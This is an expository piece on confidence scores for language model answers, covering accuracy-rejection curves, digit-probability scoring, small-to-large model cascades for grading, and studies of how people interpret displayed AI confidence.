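*Selective answering* means using only the answers that score above a threshold and rejecting the rest. The questions behind the rejected answers might go to a person or stay unanswered. An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows the trade-off by plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, lowest scores first. In the 100-answer example, accuracy is 59% when no answers are rejected, and rejecting the 40 that scored 0.3 raises it to 75%.

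Higher accuracy doesn't always mean a higher total. If each mistake subtracts 2, rejecting those 40 answers raises the total from -23 to 15. If each mistake subtracts only 0.5, rejecting them lowers the total from 38.5 to 37.5, because the correct answers among them added slightly more than the mistakes subtracted.

The example has no threshold that rejects only 20 answers. Software could pick 20 of the 40 at random, but accuracy would then be about 65%, below the 67% shown by a straight line between the two points. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) therefore recommends drawing the curve in steps. The paper compares five kinds of confidence score for Qwen3-32B by the area under this curve. Sampling agreement, based on only four answers per question, ranked first with straight lines and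 last with steps.

Stated confidence also offers few usable thresholds, because models repeat a small set of numbers. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight different scores, and more than half of its answers were scored exactly 0.95. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers, and the rest were 97.9% accurate. Reaching at least 98% required the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

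That jump matters less than its size suggests. The published counts imply about 869 sentences, with 14 mistakes among the 664 answers kept at the lower threshold. With one fewer mistake, accuracy would have reached 98.0% without rejecting any more answers. The higher threshold also exceeded the target, with 98.7% accuracy. Still, no threshold would have let a developer reject 30% of the answers.

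Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits that the model could have written:

score = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d), for d from 0 to 9.

For example, a model might write "95" after giving the first digit a 0.7 probability of being 9 and a 0.3 probability of being 8, and the second digit a 0.8 probability of being 5 and a 0.2 probability of being 0. The first digit contributes 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 and the second contributes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, so the score is 91. Another answer with a stated 95 would usually get a slightly different score, which breaks the tie. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.

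With these scores, Qwen3-32B reached 98% accuracy on the film reviews by rejecting 28.1% of its answers. On each of four datasets, the method produced at least 630 distinct scores, compared with at most 12 for ordinary stated confidence. It needs token probabilities but no extra calls to the model. It hardly changed the average AUROC (0.661 to 0.670) or the expected calibration error (0.235 to 0.234). Its main benefit is a finer choice of thresholds, and the scores still need a calibration map.

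### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Rejected answers can also go to a larger, more expensive model. This arrangement is called a *cascade*. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth 1 + c, so passing a case on pays when

(p of the large model − p of the small model) × (1 + c) > the price of the extra call.

A low score from the small model is therefore not enough reason to pass a case to the large model. If the large model is just as likely to get it wrong, passing it on wastes money.

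Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades on 2,100 grading decisions at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. Each decision was whether a student's conversation with a chatbot showed understanding of a particular point in mathematics. A small model decided and stated its confidence, and when its confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a large model from the same company. Burleigh measured agreement with expert graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. He chose the cheapest threshold that kept the cascade's kappa within 0.02 of the large model's.

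| Small and large model | Distinct scores | Passed on | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 13 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 36 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 3 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The cost saving is relative to using the large model for everything. Claude Haiku's scores best separated right decisions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.757 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.678 for Gemini Flash-Lite.

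Flash-Lite gave almost every decision a score close to 1 and used only three different values, so no threshold brought its cascade within 0.02 of the large model. Even so, the tiny differences between its scores picked out harder cases: its kappa was 0.25 on the cases it passed on and 0.83 on those it kept. The cascade closed about 60% of the gap between the small and large models, but Flash-Lite had no way to pass on a few more cases to close the rest. Burleigh's conclusion that such scores can't identify which cases to pass on is therefore too strong.

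GPT-5.4-nano passed nearly half its cases to its large partner. Burleigh attributes this to underconfidence, but a likelier reason is that nano started much further behind its partner than Haiku did, so it needed more help to come within 0.02. Underconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because Burleigh tuned the threshold on graded decisions. If all of nano's scores had been higher, the best threshold would have been higher too, and the same cases would have fallen below it.

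The comparison within each company also does not show that Haiku alone matched the experts' answers slightly better than the GPT cascade did, at less than half the cost.

### What people do with a displayed score

Software can apply a threshold exactly, but a person has to interpret the score and decide what to do. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge answers without seeing a score. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models. Scores calculated from the models' token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates had AUROCs of only about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell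 right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the explanations included phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's score. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better answer and no way to look one up.

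Displayed numbers have had small effects on what people believe. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some replies came with a confidence level chosen by the researchers, given as a percentage (85% or 30%), a label ("high" or "low") or a change of wording. Across all formats, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence replies at 3.62. That difference, about a sixth of a standard deviation, is tiny given that the high-confidence replies were presented as far more likely to be correct. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the format.

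In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the score represents and how the system calculates it.

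Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. One group saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, stated by the model itself. These people became less confident in their own answers but did not agree with the model more often. Another group saw the uncertainty of each word, calculated from token probabilities, and agreed with the model more. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately used the scores as the model produced them, including overconfident ones, so better-calibrated scores might have helped more.

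The clearest improvement in decisions comes from an experiment that used a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, rather than a language model. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, job and education. Four of the five groups saw the classifier's predictions, which were right in 32 of the 40 cases. After each decision, all participants learned whether they were right.

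| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The prediction and a confidence score for this case | 82.5% |
| The prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without AI, and only they did better than the AI alone. They made about 33 correct decisions out of 40, compared with about 31 for people without AI and 32 (80%) for the AI. The one-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, so a score for the case and a record of accuracy on similar cases worked about equally well. The overall accuracy figure added almost nothing. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), an earlier experiment with credit and census data,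 also found that showing uncertainty improved decisions slightly more than showing the prediction alone.

None of these experiments compared a number, a phrase and a record of past accuracy on the same decisions. The evidence for numbers and for records on similar cases comes from a task that people could do fairly well on their own, and they got feedback after every decision. Matched phrases helped people judge a language model's answers but did not help them choose better answers.

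People who know how often an AI has been right can still follow its advice too rarely. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its predictions. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as on earlier ones, they would have scored about 76% by copying its answers.

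Scores for individual cases carry the opposite risk, because they make confident mistakes more persuasive. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that half had misleadingly high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the confidence score had 2.8 times the odds of following these confident mistakes and 0.6 times the odds of following the others. For people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases, the figures were 1.9 and 0.55, not significantly different.

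A later article for physicians about the same experiment, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), recommends showing the AI's record on similar cases and calls it especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results support only the weaker claim that the record may mislead people less than a confidence score does. People who saw the record still followed confident mistakes more often than people who saw only the prediction.
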